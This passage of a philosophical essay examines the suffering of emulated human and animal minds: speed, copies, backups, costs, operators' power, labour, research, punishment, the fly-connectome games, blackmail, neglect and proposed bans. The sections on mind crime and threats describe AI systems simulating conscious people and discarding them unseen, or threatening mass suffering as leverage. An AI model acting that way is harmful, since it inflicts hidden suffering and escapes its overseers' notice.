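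Pausing sets the speed to zero. The emulation presumably feels nothing during a pause, and when it starts again it has no sense that time has passed. A pause therefore stops suffering, but it also lets an emulation outlast everyone who knew it. The woman could be frightened for a minute, spend 200 years in storage and resume in what feels to her like the next second, still frightened and now under the control of strangers.

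The operator can also save the emulation's state and restore it later, which erases its memory of everything after the save. Each time the operator restores that state, the emulation lives through the same period again.

Finally, the operator can copy the emulation. A hundred copies in pain for a year go through a hundred subjective years of pain between them, although none of them experiences more than one. (Which copy, if any, is the original woman is a question about identity, and the pain is just as bad whatever the answer.)

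### The finite-state limit

A computer's memory puts a limit on how many different things an emulation can go through. A memory of *N* bits can be in at most 2<sup>N</sup> states. Suppose that the run is deterministic, so that each state fixes the next, and closed, so that nothing comes in from outside. Then:

1. After 2<sup>N</sup> steps, the machine has been in 2<sup>N</sup> + 1 states, counting the one it started in.
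2. Only 2<sup>N</sup> different states exist, so at least one has come up twice.
3. The same state always has the same successor, so the machine now goes round the same loop until someone stops it.

Highfield's rounded calculation falls to zero and stays there, so it is a loop of one state. Eon's fly brain is silent when it has no input, and is then in a similar loop.

For a human emulation, the limit is far too large to matter. *Applications of Algorithmic Probability to the Philosophy of Mind* (Leuenberger, 2017) puts the memory capacity of a human brain at a petabyte or more. A petabyte is 8 × 10<sup>15</sup> bits, so the number of possible states is about a one followed by 2.4 quadrillion zeros. A computer taking a billion billion steps every second until the last ordinary stars burn out, in about 100 trillion years, would take fewer than 10<sup>40</sup> steps. Even a 133-bit memory,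 which holds about 17 letters of text, has more possible states than that.

A particular run could fall into a loop much earlier, for instance if the emulation's activity died out or settled into something like a seizure. But only a closed, deterministic emulation has to loop, so one that talks to people or has random noise added may never loop.

A loop wouldn't necessarily end the suffering either. If the loop contained an hour of pain, that hour would recur on every pass. The woman couldn't get used to it or realise that it was repeating, because any memory of an earlier pass would change her state and break the loop.

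### What a subjective year would cost

Power and money run out much sooner than states do. The electricity for one subjective year costs:

cost = power × 8,760 hours × price per kilowatt-hour ÷ speed

Suppose an emulation draws 10 megawatts at normal speed and electricity costs 8 cents per kilowatt-hour. Ten megawatts is 10,000 kilowatts, so a year of electricity costs 10,000 × 8,760 hours × $0.08, or about $7 million. Hardware, repairs and staff would add to that. Nobody knows how much power a real emulation would draw, but at a similar price, somebody would have to approve the bill every year and would probably ask what the emulation was for.

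Speeding up the emulation doesn't by itself make a subjective year cheaper. Shulman and Bostrom cite Robin Hanson's estimate that running twice as fast takes close to twice the hardware, up to speeds well beyond a human's. At 1,000 times normal speed, the emulation would draw 10 gigawatts, roughly the output of ten large nuclear reactors. One week would cost about $134 million and contain 19 subjective years, so each subjective year would still cost $7 million. As speeds approach the limits of the technology, each further increase costs more, so a subjective year becomes more expensive.

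If the energy needed for the same emulation halved every two years, the annual electricity bill would fall to about $6,800 after 20 years and less than $7 after 40. Faster processors alone wouldn't achieve this, since the links between chips and, according to Zanichelli and colleagues, memory capacity matter more. But the laws of physics allow a very low figure, since a living brain uses about 20 watts, which would cost $14 a year at 8 cents per kilowatt-hour.

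If an emulation cost $7 million a year to run, its suffering would fairly reliably end when the money ran out. At $6,800 a year, a customer who left the company $350,000 could fund her emulation indefinitely, if the money earned 2 percent a year above inflation. If something went wrong with her emulation, the fund would keep paying for the electricity long after anyone had last checked on her. At $7 a year, the company might not notice the cost.

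### Does a sped-up hour count for more?

The arithmetic so far has counted 19 subjective years of pain as 19 years of pain, even if they pass in a week. Shulman and Bostrom think subjective time is the right measure of how much someone gains from a longer life, and it seems natural to apply the same measure to suffering. *The Subjective Experience of Time* takes a similar view of animals, on the grounds that an animal's rate of experience determines how many moments of pain it has in a given period. It estimates a 70 percent chance that this rate differs between species in ways that matter morally. Some flies can see a light flickering more than 200 times a second, while humans see a steady light above about 60 flickers a second.

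Mogensen disagrees in *Welfare and Felt Duration* (2025). He argues that if two pains are equally intense and last equally long by the clock, one isn't worse just because it feels longer. He first distinguishes felt duration from beliefs about duration. Someone who is in pain for six minutes but believes it lasted five is no better off for the mistake. So if felt duration matters, it must be part of the experience itself, and he considers two theories of what it could be.

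According to one theory, time seems to slow down when a person's thoughts speed up compared with events around her. This would explain why people in accidents often report that everything happened slowly. One student whose steering failed at 60 miles an hour said the car seemed to take five minutes to stop, when it took a few seconds. But Mogensen sees no reason why a pain should be worse just because other thoughts are passing more quickly. Faster thinking might make the pain more intense, for example by giving the person more time to dread it, but then the pain would be worse because of its intensity.

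On the other theory, experience is a series of frames, like a film, and time feels slower when there are more frames per second. Mogensen objects that a mind with continuous experience also seems possible. If that mind's whole unbroken experience counted as one frame, eight hours of pain would be no worse for it than one second.

More frames could make a pain worse if people were briefly unconscious between them, because extra frames would fill the gaps. Suppose that each burst of pain lasts *x* milliseconds and each gap lasts *y*. Even closing the gaps completely would multiply the pain by no more than:

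1 + *y*/*x*

If the bursts of consciousness lasted 30 milliseconds and the gaps between them 70, speeding up the emulation could make the pain at most a little over three times worse. A thousandfold speed-up could make it a thousand times worse only if people were conscious for a thousandth of their waking lives. Even then, the pain would be worse because it took up more clock time.

The best argument against measuring suffering by clock time is a thought experiment by Mogensen. Tiny probes record the brain activity of a woman called Simone from birth to death. After she dies, people use the recordings to simulate her life at different speeds. One simulation takes less than an hour and another takes decades, but all of them perform the same calculations, and every version of Simone has the same thoughts and feelings in the same order. Most people think that all of these lives contain the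 same amount of happiness and suffering, which suggests that the amount doesn't depend on how long the simulation takes to run.

Mogensen replies with the example of a mind that has almost no memory and feels a steady pain for one second. If the pain lasts two seconds instead, every moment of the longer experience matches a moment of the shorter one, and the mind could never tell which it was having. Yet two seconds of pain is surely worse than one. So one experience can be worse than another even if the mind having them can't tell them apart.

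The example is convincing, but it differs from Simone's case. The mind that suffers for two seconds goes through twice as much brain activity, assuming it runs at the same speed, whereas the fast and slow Simones go through the same amount. Someone could therefore say that what counts is how much pain-producing activity takes place. Mogensen doubts that mental activity has natural units for comparing very different minds, such as a fly's and a person's. But two runs of the same emulation can be compared by counting their steps.

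Computer hardware creates another problem for measuring pain by clock time. At a low clock rate, a transistor switches about as fast as usual and then waits longer for the next tick, so a slow run is much like a normal run with many tiny pauses. If the woman feels nothing when the company pauses her for a week, it is hard to see why these tiny pauses should make her headache worse. Mogensen could answer that experience continues through very short gaps, but then there must be some length at which a gap interrupts it.

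For these reasons, subjective time looks like the better measure for emulations, though Mogensen is right that nobody has a good theory of why it should be. Even a reader who mostly agrees with Mogensen has reason to worry about speed. Someone who is 80 percent confident in clock time and 20 percent confident in subjective time would count one clock week of pain at 1,000 times normal speed as 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 1,000 weeks, or nearly four years. Slow emulations are also more worrying if clock time is the right measure. If the first human emulations run a hundred times slower than a brain, one subjective hour of pain will count as more than four days by the clock.

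### Do two identical runs hold twice the suffering?

Suppose the company runs the woman's emulation on two computers at once, so that one can take over if the other fails. Both start in the same state and receive the same inputs, so they stay exactly in step. If she is in pain, is there twice as much pain?

Bostrom (2006), in *Quantity of experience*, argues that two identical brains have two separate experiences, a view he calls Duplication. Unification is the opposite view, that they share a single experience. If Unification were true, copying a brain in agony would do no harm, as long as the copy stayed identical. Bostrom finds it far-fetched that torturing someone could be less wrong because an exact copy of her brain exists somewhere else.

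His argument is stronger if the universe is infinite, as some cosmological evidence suggests. Every possible state of a human brain would then almost certainly occur somewhere, whatever anyone on Earth did. Under Unification, nobody could cause any pain, because every pain would already exist. A brain might even start producing experience only when it reached a state found nowhere else, and stop two minutes later.

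Zuboff (1990), in *One Self*, defends Unification by comparing an experience to a novel. A shop with two copies of *Huckleberry Finn* still has only one novel and one Huck. Zuboff also imagines two identical brains at opposite ends of a table, receiving identical signals. A scientist swaps matching quarters of the brains, one pair at a time. You never seem to have moved to the other end of the table, but after the last swap, all of your brain is there. Zuboff concludes that you were at both ends from the start, having one experience in two places. Bostrom replies that two identical streams of experience exist throughout. He thinks it doesn't matter whether we say the brains have changed places or swapped all their material.

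Some people find Unification intuitive when they think about survival. In *The Moral Status of Independent Identical Copies*, Wei Dai imagines that everyone lives in a simulation with 100 identical copies, and that the organisation running them is short of money. It can either shut down 99 copies or take a gamble with a 1 percent chance of saving all 100 and a 99 percent chance of losing them all. On average, one copy survives either way, but Dai would much rather keep one for certain. This suggests that extra copies add little value.

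The intuition seems much weaker for pain. Suppose that 100 identical copies of the woman are in agony, and an engineer can either switch off 99 of them or take a 2 percent chance of switching off all 100. Unification implies that the engineer should take the 2 percent chance, because switching off 99 copies does no good if the last one still feels the same pain, but this is very hard to believe. Dai's example may show only that people value the survival of at least one copy of a world, as a library might care more about its last copy of a book than its tenth.

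A different objection is that the number of copies isn't always clear. *The ethics of copying conscious states and the many worlds* describes a view that this number can't matter because it isn't well defined. Bostrom himself imagines a case where counting is difficult, in which every wire in a computer is split lengthwise and insulation is slid between the halves until there are two computers. He thinks the second experience appears when the insulation goes in, because each half could then respond independently to different inputs. If the insulation leaks, he argues, there could be a fractional number of experiences.

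Schwitzgebel and Nelson (2025), in *When Counting Conscious Subjects, the Result Needn’t Always Be a Determinate Whole Number*, likewise deny that the number of minds must always be a definite whole number. But some cases can still be clear. The company's two computers could be clearly separate, for example, if they were in different countries with no connection between them. Dung, writing about AI systems in general, accepts that how people count minds affects some questions, such as whether ending a conversation kills anyone, but thinks it makes much less difference to how much suffering there is.

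In practice, Unification would rarely excuse suffering in a second copy, because as soon as two copies receive different inputs or different random noise, their experiences differ and both sides agree that there are two experiences. The dispute matters mainly for backup systems that run in exact synchrony, and the company could avoid it by keeping its spare copy in storage.

### A minute repeated or one long ordeal

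Restoring a saved state raises a similar problem. Suppose the operator saves the woman's emulation just before a minute of severe pain, runs that minute, restores the saved state and repeats this a million times. Each time, she believes it is the first. The repeats last almost two years in total. Is that better or worse than the same amount of continuous pain that she remembers?

Zuboff thinks an experience is one and the same whenever and wherever it happens, which implies that the repeats add nothing if they are exact. *Consciousness of simulations and uploads* more conventionally assumes that a brain put back into an earlier state, with the same input, goes through exactly the same experience again. If Bostrom is right about copies, each repeat also adds to the total, since it would be odd if two runs counted twice side by side but only once in a row. If an emulation were caught in an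 endless loop, Zuboff's view implies that it would contain only one lap's worth of pain, while on Bostrom's the total would grow for as long as the machine ran.

The repeats are harmful even if they are forgotten. The mind Mogensen describes, which has almost no memory, is worse off after two seconds of pain than after one, although it never knows that the first second happened. The same should be true of a woman who forgets each minute.

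If every repeat counts, the comparison depends on how memory changes the pain. Let *p* be how bad one minute is without any memory of the minutes before it, and let *m*<sub>k</sub> be whatever those memories add to minute *k*. For *n* minutes:

repeated minute = *np*

long ordeal = *np* + (*m*<sub>1</sub> + *m*<sub>2</sub> + … + *m*<sub>n</sub>)

A long ordeal could be worse or better than a repeated first minute, depending on whether memory adds to the suffering overall or relieves it. Mogensen notes that pain feels worse when people pay attention to it, expect it to increase or tend to imagine the worst. Someone who remembers a year of pain has good reason to expect another, and she may also lose hope. But she might learn to distract herself, or discover that the pain comes in waves and always eases by evening. A woman who keeps returning to the first minute can't learn anything, and she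 feels the shock every time.

How much the woman suffers also depends on which minute the operator saves. If she is already exhausted and desperate, each repeat starts with that despair, so erasing her memory does not relieve it. If she is calm, the repeated minute is probably easier to bear than a late minute of the long ordeal.

Schwitzgebel, in *New in Draft*, suggests that erasing memories by restoring a backup may be more or less like death, depending on how much the backup differs from the mind it replaces. Losing a minute would hardly be like death. Restoring a ten-year-old backup to free the woman from her memories of a terrible decade would be much closer to it, and she would still have lived through the decade.

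### Would the mind adapt or break down?

Chronic pain gives some reason to doubt that an emulation would eventually get used to its suffering. The pain can last for decades without fading, and in some patients the nervous system becomes more sensitive, until even a light touch hurts. Many patients do learn to live with their pain and enjoy their lives again, but they usually have other things to enjoy, and their pain often varies from day to day. An emulation with constant pain and nothing else to do might have much less chance to adapt.

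People react differently to isolation. Some prisoners in solitary confinement become depressed or harm themselves. Albert Woodfox spent more than 40 years in solitary confinement in Louisiana, and after his release in 2016 he wrote a memoir and spoke in public about prisons. In solitary, he had books, letters, and some contact with other prisoners. His case shows that such conditions don't destroy everyone, but it can't show how a typical person would cope, let alone someone with no contact at all.

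There is also no human evidence about pain that lasts longer than a lifetime. We don't know whether a person in pain for 300 years would be numb by then, or insane, or much the same as after 30. An emulation with a fixed number of synapses might gradually lose its older memories, so after several centuries the woman might no longer remember having a son, or a time before the pain. Forgetting would remove some sources of grief, but she would also no longer know that life can be different.

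The suffering could continue after a breakdown. People with severe depression or psychosis can suffer terribly without being able to explain what is wrong. The suffering would end only if the emulation became unconscious or stopped having unpleasant experiences. Even then, an operator who thought the program had crashed might restore it from an earlier backup, in which the woman could still suffer.

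Whether an emulation could adapt also depends on how it was made. Getting used to something is a kind of learning, so an emulation built on one of the simpler models that can't learn might find its thousandth hour of pain just like its first. An operator could also change how quickly an emulation that can learn adapts. Shulman and Bostrom suggest weakening boredom and tolerance so that digital minds could go on enjoying the same pleasures. The same kind of change to the circuits that help people get used to pain would keep the pain from fading.

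## What an operator can do to an emulation, and why anyone would make it suffer

Whoever can set an emulation's speed, restore it from a backup and change how quickly it gets used to pain has more power over it than any jailer has had over a prisoner. Chomanski describes this power with a definition of vulnerability from the philosopher Nicholas Vrousalis. B is vulnerable to A if:

1. B lacks something that B needs in order to flourish.
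2. B can get it only from A.
3. A is free to withhold it.

The dying woman's emulation depends on the company in this way for nearly everything, including electricity, a working camera and a line to her son. Chomanski treats vulnerability as a matter of degree. The emulation would be less vulnerable if several independent companies could supply what she needs, if she could live well enough without those things, or if the company could refuse to provide them only for certain reasons. Like a hospital patient on a ventilator, she depends on others to stay alive, but unlike the patient's nurses, the company can also rewrite her memories.

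Chomanski quotes Sandberg's list of what makes emulations so vulnerable. Anyone with access to the system can erase an emulation or alter its mental states. The emulation may have no control over the hardware it runs on. People can also copy it without its knowledge. The woman could be chatting happily with her son while a stolen copy of her runs on a stranger's machine. The thief would then also be an operator, but one not bound by any contract. How often this happens would depend on computer security. Eckersley and Sandberg (2014) consider the possibility that computers can never be made secure, but tentatively lean towards thinking that the machines running emulations could be.

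Eric Schwitzgebel and Mara Garza compare the operator of a simulated world to a god. The operator could adjust an inhabitant's psychology directly, send disasters, raise the dead and change the past by returning to a save point. They conclude that the operator would also have a god's obligations.

Adults often make themselves vulnerable, such as when they fall in love or board a plane. Chomanski answers that people rarely need their friends to stay alive, and that passengers choose to fly. Nobody can ask an emulation beforehand whether it wants to exist. Chomanski's answer is weaker for the woman, who signed a contract and remembers signing it, but she couldn't have known who would run the company decades later.

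Chomanski uses a thought experiment to ask whether it is wrong to give anyone this much power. A genie offers a man named Balthasar a child with good prospects, grown from a frozen embryo. The genie will also hide a device in the child's body that lets Balthasar change the child's mood, intelligence and personality, or kill the child, at the press of a button. Chomanski thinks it is permissible for Balthasar to accept if everyone in his world always acts justly, but not if people there are selfish and enjoy hurting others. The device is the same in both worlds, so the answer depends on how people are likely to use it. Some political philosophers would disagree, because they think a slave with a kind master is still a slave. But their objection is about the child's lack of freedom, and whether the child suffers still depends on what Balthasar wants.

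### Trap situations

Story (2024), in *Cryonics*, defines a trap situation as one in which a person's life has permanently stopped being worth living and the person can't end it. People with late-stage Alzheimer's disease or untreatable depression are often already in one.

In Story's main example, a company uploads a man to a virtual world that runs at 10,000 times normal speed. He finds life there unbearably tedious and wants to leave, but the company doesn't let residents end their lives because it makes money from them. It keeps the world running for 50 years, which he experiences as 500,000 years, about a hundred times the length of recorded history.

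Nobody in the example wants the man to suffer, and nobody hurts him. Story uses the case to question a standard argument for freezing one's brain. He says such an outcome is a live possibility but gives no probability. He contrasts it with two other scenarios. One is that we all live in a simulation whose makers will torture anyone who tries to cheat death, which Story thinks people can ignore because there is no evidence for it. The other is that a revival goes wrong and causes a few minutes of pain and confusion before the person dies for good, which he considers roughly equivalent to never waking up.

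Emulation changes both parts of the definition. A human body eventually fails regardless of what anyone wants, but an emulation can stop only if its operator allows it, and the operator could still restore a backup. It is also harder to say that an emulation's life has *permanently* ceased to be worth living, because the operator could improve its mood or surroundings at any time. After 400,000 years, a new owner might give the man something to do. Whether he is in a trap therefore depends partly on decisions that other people haven't made yet and that he can't foresee.

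### Labour

Operators are most likely to create emulations in large numbers to put them to work. An operator with one good emulated engineer and enough hardware could make a thousand copies of her the same day. Shulman and Bostrom note that hardware can multiply quickly as long as its output pays for it, so the number of digital minds could grow exponentially.

The economist Robin Hanson's book *The Age of Em* (2016) describes what such an economy might look like. Emulations do nearly all the work and might all live in a few giant cities. Scientific American's *Should We Let Uploaded Brains Take Over the World?* points out that these cities would be easy to bomb. Competition between copies pushes wages down to roughly the cost of running them. Hanson still thinks the workers might be content. Employers would mostly copy a few exceptionally productive people, who tend to like working, and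 happy workers usually get more done. An emulation needn't be hungry, cold or ill, and a pleasant virtual home costs very little. Hanson also points out that most people in history lived close to subsistence and still found their lives worth living.

These are good reasons to think that labour doesn't require suffering, but they don't show that competition would remove it. An employer can measure output much more easily than happiness, so if an anxious copy of an accountant completed 3 percent more tax returns than a calm one, the employer would have a reason to copy the anxious one. Chicken farming is a discouraging precedent, because breeders selected for fast growth, and many chickens now have trouble walking. Farmers gain nothing from the lameness, but preventing it would mean slower growth.

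Slavery is the obvious human precedent. Owners in the Americas relied on the whip in the fields, where a driver could see who was slowing down, but often offered skilled workers money or the chance to buy their freedom. Emulations would probably do skilled work, which is a weak reason to expect that operators would rely less on pain. But an operator, unlike a slave owner, can save a worker's state on a good morning, try a thousand ways of getting her to agree to a job, and restore her after each failure. Once it finds a lie or a threat that works, it can use that on every copy.

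qntm's short story "Lena" describes a similar case. As *Vat Brains Dream of Deletion* (2023) explains, it is written as a future encyclopaedia article about MMAcevedo, a scan of a man called Miguel. Miguel agreed to be scanned but loses control of the scan, and people all over the world run copies of him as workers. They value the scan because it wakes up cheerful and cooperative, while most others panic. The article's flat tone suits the motive of these users, who don't hate Miguel but have jobs for him to do.

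An operator might not need emulations for work. If ordinary AI systems can do the same jobs, it would make little sense to pay for a detailed copy of a brain, including its capacity for boredom and grief. Neuroscientists' median estimate for human emulation was 2125, which gives AI developers a lot of time to make emulated workers unnecessary.

### Research and mind crime

Scientists have a more lasting reason to want emulations, because no other kind of program can show how a particular brain works. IEET's *How much should we care for virtual mice?* (2015), an introduction to a talk by Sandberg, calls a perfect software copy of an animal "the ideal lab animal". A researcher could start two virtual mice from the same saved state and give a drug to only one, and the experiment would be better controlled than any with living mice.

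Most of this work, such as a study of how mice find their way through a maze, wouldn't need the animal to suffer. A test of a painkiller would, unless the pain can be so mild or brief that it hardly counts, and so would many experiments on fear and depression. British law already allows some suffering of this kind. As *The Interests of Digital Minds* explains, anyone who experiments on living vertebrates needs a licence, and every application requires weighing the harms against the benefits. A regulator who applied the same test to emulated mice would sometimes approve painful experiments too.

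Experiments on people have a worse history. From 1932 to 1972, the US Public Health Service watched about 400 Black men in Alabama go without treatment for syphilis to see how the disease progressed, which required the men to stay ill. Story worries about something similar for a person revived in the distant future, who might be a rare source of information about the past. Historians could simply ask her questions, but someone who wanted to know how twenty-first-century brains responded to stress might deliberately put her under stress, particularly if that society thought of her as a specimen.

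Researchers might also experiment on emulations of themselves. Live Science reports Sandberg's point that an emulation could take a fatal risk and then be restored from a backup, losing only its most recent memories. He calls this a partial death and thinks it may not be as bad as ordinary death. Current research ethics forbids some experiments even on willing scientists, but Sandberg notes that views about acceptable suffering have changed before. A scientist's emulation would remember volunteering, which makes the experiment somewhat easier to justify. But if it changed its mind an hour in, it could withdraw only if the operator let it, and restoring the backup afterwards wouldn't undo what it had already experienced.

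The operator might itself be an AI. "Mind crime" is Nick Bostrom's term, from his book *Superintelligence*, for suffering inside an AI system's own computations. An entry on GreaterWrong gives the standard example, in which an advanced AI predicts how people will behave by simulating them in various situations. The simulations are so detailed that they are conscious, and the AI discards them when it has its answer. Such an AI could do enormous harm without affecting anything outside its own computer, so people watching only its actions in the world would miss it.

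A LessWrong entry describes how an AI might make simulated people suffer as a side effect of predicting what real people will do. The more accurately it needs to predict someone, the closer its model may have to come to a working copy. If the AI is predicting what a woman would do in a burning building, an accurate model of her will be frightened. How likely this is depends on whether accurate prediction requires so much detail. People predict their friends fairly well without emulating them, and an AI with other uses for its computing power would have reason to prefer a model that needs less of it. The simulated people would also have to share enough of a brain's organisation to be conscious, which a model that only matched behaviour might not.

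Some writers now use the term more broadly. According to Ethics Unwrapped's *AI Ethics*, Nathan Rourke's 2025 book *Mind Crime* applies it to any abuse or exploitation of digital minds, which would include overworking emulated accountants.

If it were widespread enough, mind crime would be an s-risk, meaning a risk of suffering on a scale far beyond any that has existed on Earth. Sotala and Gloor argue that just as a person can suffer a fate worse than death, a civilisation could suffer one worse than extinction. They cite an estimate that a single star could support 10<sup>25</sup> minds. If only one in a billion of them were suffering, there would be 10<sup>16</sup> suffering minds, more than a million times the number of people alive today. The estimate assumes technology that nobody has, so it is little help in judging how likely an s-risk is. But in a civilisation of that size, a very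 rare kind of mistake could cause more suffering than there has been in all of human history.

### Punishment

Punishment is usually meant to involve hardship. In August 2013, Roache's *Enhanced punishment* discussed a couple whom a British court had just sentenced to life in prison, with a minimum of thirty years, for murdering a four-year-old boy. She called the sentence "almost laughably inadequate" and asked whether technology could make such sentences more severe. Her suggestions included extending prisoners' lives, making time seem to pass more slowly, and replacing prison officers with robots. She also considered uploading criminals and running them at a million times normal speed. An uploaded criminal could then serve a thousand years in about eight and a half hours, at much less cost to the taxpayer, and spend a few more hours in rehabilitation.

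The post became notorious in March 2014, after the magazine *Aeon* interviewed Roache and her colleagues Anders Sandberg and Hannah Maslen. Gizmodo republished part of the interview, including a question about whether it would be unethical to make a murderer experience a thousand-year sentence in his mind. The New Atlantis called the idea a "cartoon supervillain proposal". *Reconsidering the Ethics of Enhanced Punishment*, on the same Oxford blog as the original post, referred to Roache's approval of such technology.

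Roache added a note to her post saying that she doesn't advocate these methods. In *The future of punishment*, a clarification, she explained that she and her colleagues were writing a paper on how technology might change punishment and what ethical problems would follow. An interviewer in *More cyborg justice* (2014) told her that almost everyone had still read her as supporting harsh punishment, at least in general.

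That reading had some basis. In her post, she assumes that retribution is appropriate in the boy's case, and in the comments she says it should be possible to make the most severe sentences more unpleasant without torture. But she adds that she doesn't condone making prisoners' lives so bad that they aren't worth living, which would rule out deliberately putting anyone in a trap situation. She also had doubts about uploading, and thought philosophers might never settle whether it moves a criminal onto a computer or merely copies him.

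Punishing a copy may mean punishing someone who never touched the victim. The copy would remember the crime and might feel guilty about it, but the same is true of a backup made years later. If a hundred copies exist, it is hard to see why a court should punish one of them, or all.

It is also unclear what the state would gain. A prison keeps dangerous people away from others for years, but an eight-hour sentence would not. The threat might not deter people who think the uploaded prisoner would be someone else. Rehabilitation takes time but doesn't require misery. That leaves retribution, and the best reply to it seems to be one that a reader gave Roache. Governments have always had easy ways to make punishments as painful as the crimes, such as whips and racks, and Britain gave them up as wrong. If that judgement is right, it also applies to making an upload suffer on a fast computer.

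Some governments still use cruel punishments, and emulation would remove some of the practical limits on them: prisoners die, guards talk and cells cost money. In a scene from the television series *Black Mirror*, a police officer going home for Christmas changes a setting so that a suspect's copy experiences a thousand years a minute. If he stayed away for two days, the copy would live through nearly three million years.

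### Cruelty and the fly games

A few people would hurt an emulation because they enjoyed it or wanted to feel powerful. Some of them might be satisfied with a program that only acted hurt, but others would want a victim who really felt it. The nearest precedent is cruelty to animals, which continues in private even though it is a crime in many countries and most people find it repellent. Neighbours would not hear a stolen copy being hurt on a private computer. Gizmodo mentions illegal copying of digital minds among the problems that Sandberg's work raises. With a copy and enough hardware, one cruel person could do more harm than one can today.

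In September 2026, the public could play with something that looked slightly like an emulated animal. The map of the male fly's nervous system was free to download, and three days after its release a software engineer named Alex Wormuth posted a fly model learning to play the shooting game *Doom*. Gizmodo's *Google Mapped a Fruit Fly's Brain* reports that each injury in the game sent a signal to two of the model's dopamine cells. In living flies, cells of this kind help the animal learn to avoid harm, so the game was in a sense built to hurt the fly. By the end of the month there were hundreds of demonstrations. *A new prayer for the fruit fly connectome* (Webb, 2026) lists one that puts a fly on a computer's desktop. In others, the fly traded cryptocurrency or scrolled through videos.

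One uneasy Reddit user suggested that people were torturing the fly. Mineault, who had found that most of the demonstrations with public code made little real use of the brain model, replied that the virtual brains weren't conscious. In *FlyJack*, a blackjack game, a model of 138,639 neurons plays only a small part. The program presents the cards to the model as smells, and a separate part of the program, trained for the purpose, turns the resulting activity into a decision to take a card or stop. According to the game's own list of what is real, the fly's gestures and reactions are animations that a person designed, so a player who feels sorry for the fly when it loses is responding to the animator's work. The brain activity on the screen is a replay of one of five simulations that ran in advance, which makes it closer to Kanai and Ma's film of a brain than to a working brain.

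This doesn't quite prove that no fly model feels anything, because a brain model could have experiences without influencing the game next to it. But the models' neurons are all identical, the models have no hunger, hormones or background activity, and it isn't certain that even living flies feel pain. Stimulating two cells in such a model is very weak evidence of suffering. Mineault states the conclusion with more certainty than the evidence allows, but is very probably right.

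The episode is better evidence about people. Turning a scientific dataset into a game with a punishment signal took three days, and nobody needed a licence or asked an ethics committee. The players were not necessarily cruel, since most of them, like people who shoot characters in ordinary video games, had good reason to think there was nobody to hurt. They might treat a mouse that could be conscious differently, but a free download of one would presumably spread just as fast.

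Webb also thinks the models are unlikely to be sentient and doesn't want the games to stop, but is bothered by the lack of respect. If people treat a copy of a fly as a joke, Webb worries about how they will treat a copy of a cat or a baby. The worry may be exaggerated, since scientists have bred and killed enormous numbers of fruit flies without coming to treat cats or babies the same way. But people can see that a cat isn't a fly, whereas a file of a cat's brain looks much like a file of a fly's, so they would have to remember that the difference matters.

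### Threats between powerful agents

Someone might also create suffering as a bargaining tool. Suppose a thief steals a copy of the woman and tells her son that she will suffer unless he pays. The thief gains nothing from her pain in itself and would prefer the son to give in at once. Let *p* be the chance that he pays, *G* the ransom and *C* the cost of carrying out the threat if he doesn't. A thief who means the threat expects to profit if:

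*pG* > (1 − *p*)*C*

If the ransom is $1 million and there is a 5 percent chance of getting it, the left side is $50,000. When a subjective year costs $7 million in electricity, threatening the son with a year of her suffering makes no sense. If the cost falls to $6,800, the right side is about $6,500, so the same price drop that helps customers also makes the threat worthwhile for a kidnapper.

The same reasoning applies to governments or powerful AI systems that compete for territory or resources. If one of them cares about the welfare of emulations, a rival could threaten to create billions of miserable ones. Suffering on that scale would be an s-risk. This motive is especially worrying because the threat works best when the outcome is as bad as possible for the side being threatened. An employer who learned that its workers were in agony might well fix the problem, whereas a blackmailer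 would have caused the agony deliberately.

Hostage-taking and nuclear deterrence are the closest precedents. Hostage-takers sometimes carry out their threats, but nuclear powers have threatened one another's cities for decades without attacking them, partly because the other side can retaliate. A target can also make threats less useful by making it known that it never gives in, which pushes *p* towards zero. The policy works only if others believe it, and convincing them might mean refusing while real victims suffer.

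A blackmailer could fake the suffering with a program that only acted hurt, which might reduce the harm. The son couldn't easily tell the difference. But he might reasonably demand proof that the blackmailer has his mother's scan, and the simplest proof would be to run it and let him talk to her.

### Neglect

An emulation can suffer from neglect even if no one wants anything from it. Neglect saves the operator the cost of staff time, which could easily exceed the cost of running the emulation. If a year of electricity eventually costs $7 and a staff member earns $30 an hour, one hour of conversation a year costs more than four times as much as the power. A company with a million emulations would need about 500 full-time employees to give each one that hour. An emulation running at 1,000 times normal speed would experience about six weeks between hourly checks.

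Companies already lose track of computers. Data centres contain machines that nobody has used for months, and technicians leave them on because they aren't sure what switching them off would break. An emulation that couldn't speak would be easy to mistake for one of these. Chomanski cites several philosophers, including Metzinger, who fear that researchers will create suffering by accident and fail to stop it because they don't know it is there.

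Well-meant rules can also have this effect. Story imagines a virtual world that forbids its residents to end their lives, in order to protect people in a temporary crisis. But a person from an earlier century might be very different from the residents the rule was written for, and could be stuck in a life that never gets better. No one involved would be cruel or greedy, and anyone who reviewed the rule would see that it was working well for almost everyone.

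Uncertainty about consciousness makes neglect easier to excuse. *The Interests of Digital Minds* describes two pest exterminators about to release gas into a building they have sealed. One hears what might be knocking. The other asks whether it was just the wind, and when his colleague isn't sure, tells him to go ahead. Being unsure is a poor excuse when they could open the door and check in a minute. But staff might examine everything on a server and still not know whether an emulation that can't speak is conscious.

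## Safeguards for emulated minds and their weak points

If nobody can check what an emulation feels, the surest safeguard is not to create it. Any other safeguard has to protect a mind that is already running on hardware someone else controls.

### Not building

Metzinger proposes a worldwide ban, until 2050, on research that aims at artificial consciousness or knowingly risks it. His argument is short:

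1. Nobody should risk adding to the world's suffering without very good reasons.
2. Conscious machines could add an enormous amount of suffering, and people might never be able to undo it.
3. Nobody has a good theory of consciousness, or a theory of suffering that applies to any kind of hardware, so nobody can calculate the risk.
4. It is wrong to run a risk of this size that nobody can calculate.

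Metzinger thinks suffering has exploded once already, when evolution produced nervous systems capable of it. His ban would come with a duty to study suffering, and governments could lift the ban early or extend it depending on the results. Going by neuroscientists' forecasts, a ban that ended on schedule would probably expire decades before anyone could emulate a human brain, so governments would have to extend it for it to affect human emulation much.

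In *Questioning the Moratorium on Synthetic Phenomenology*, Krzanowski (2024) argues that Metzinger makes a category error by using facts about animals, which really suffer, to justify a ban on conscious machines, which are imaginary. However, safety rules often cover things that don't exist yet, such as a planned bridge. Krzanowski also reads Metzinger as saying that every conscious system suffers, but this contradicts Metzinger's four conditions for suffering. The category-error objection is weakest for emulations, because they copy the workings of brains that suffered.

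Butlin and Lappas (2025), in *Principles for Responsible AI Consciousness Research*, give a better reason to reject the ban. Research that could help someone build a conscious machine could also show how to avoid building one, or what would hurt such a machine. They also worry that companies will create conscious AI by accident. The Perceiver, an AI design, turned out to contain parts of a "global workspace", which a leading theory links to consciousness, although its designers weren't trying to build one. Butlin and Lappas would let organisations develop conscious systems only if this contributed significantly to understanding consciousness or preventing mistreatment. Developers would also have to guard against suffering, proceed in small steps and consult outside experts.

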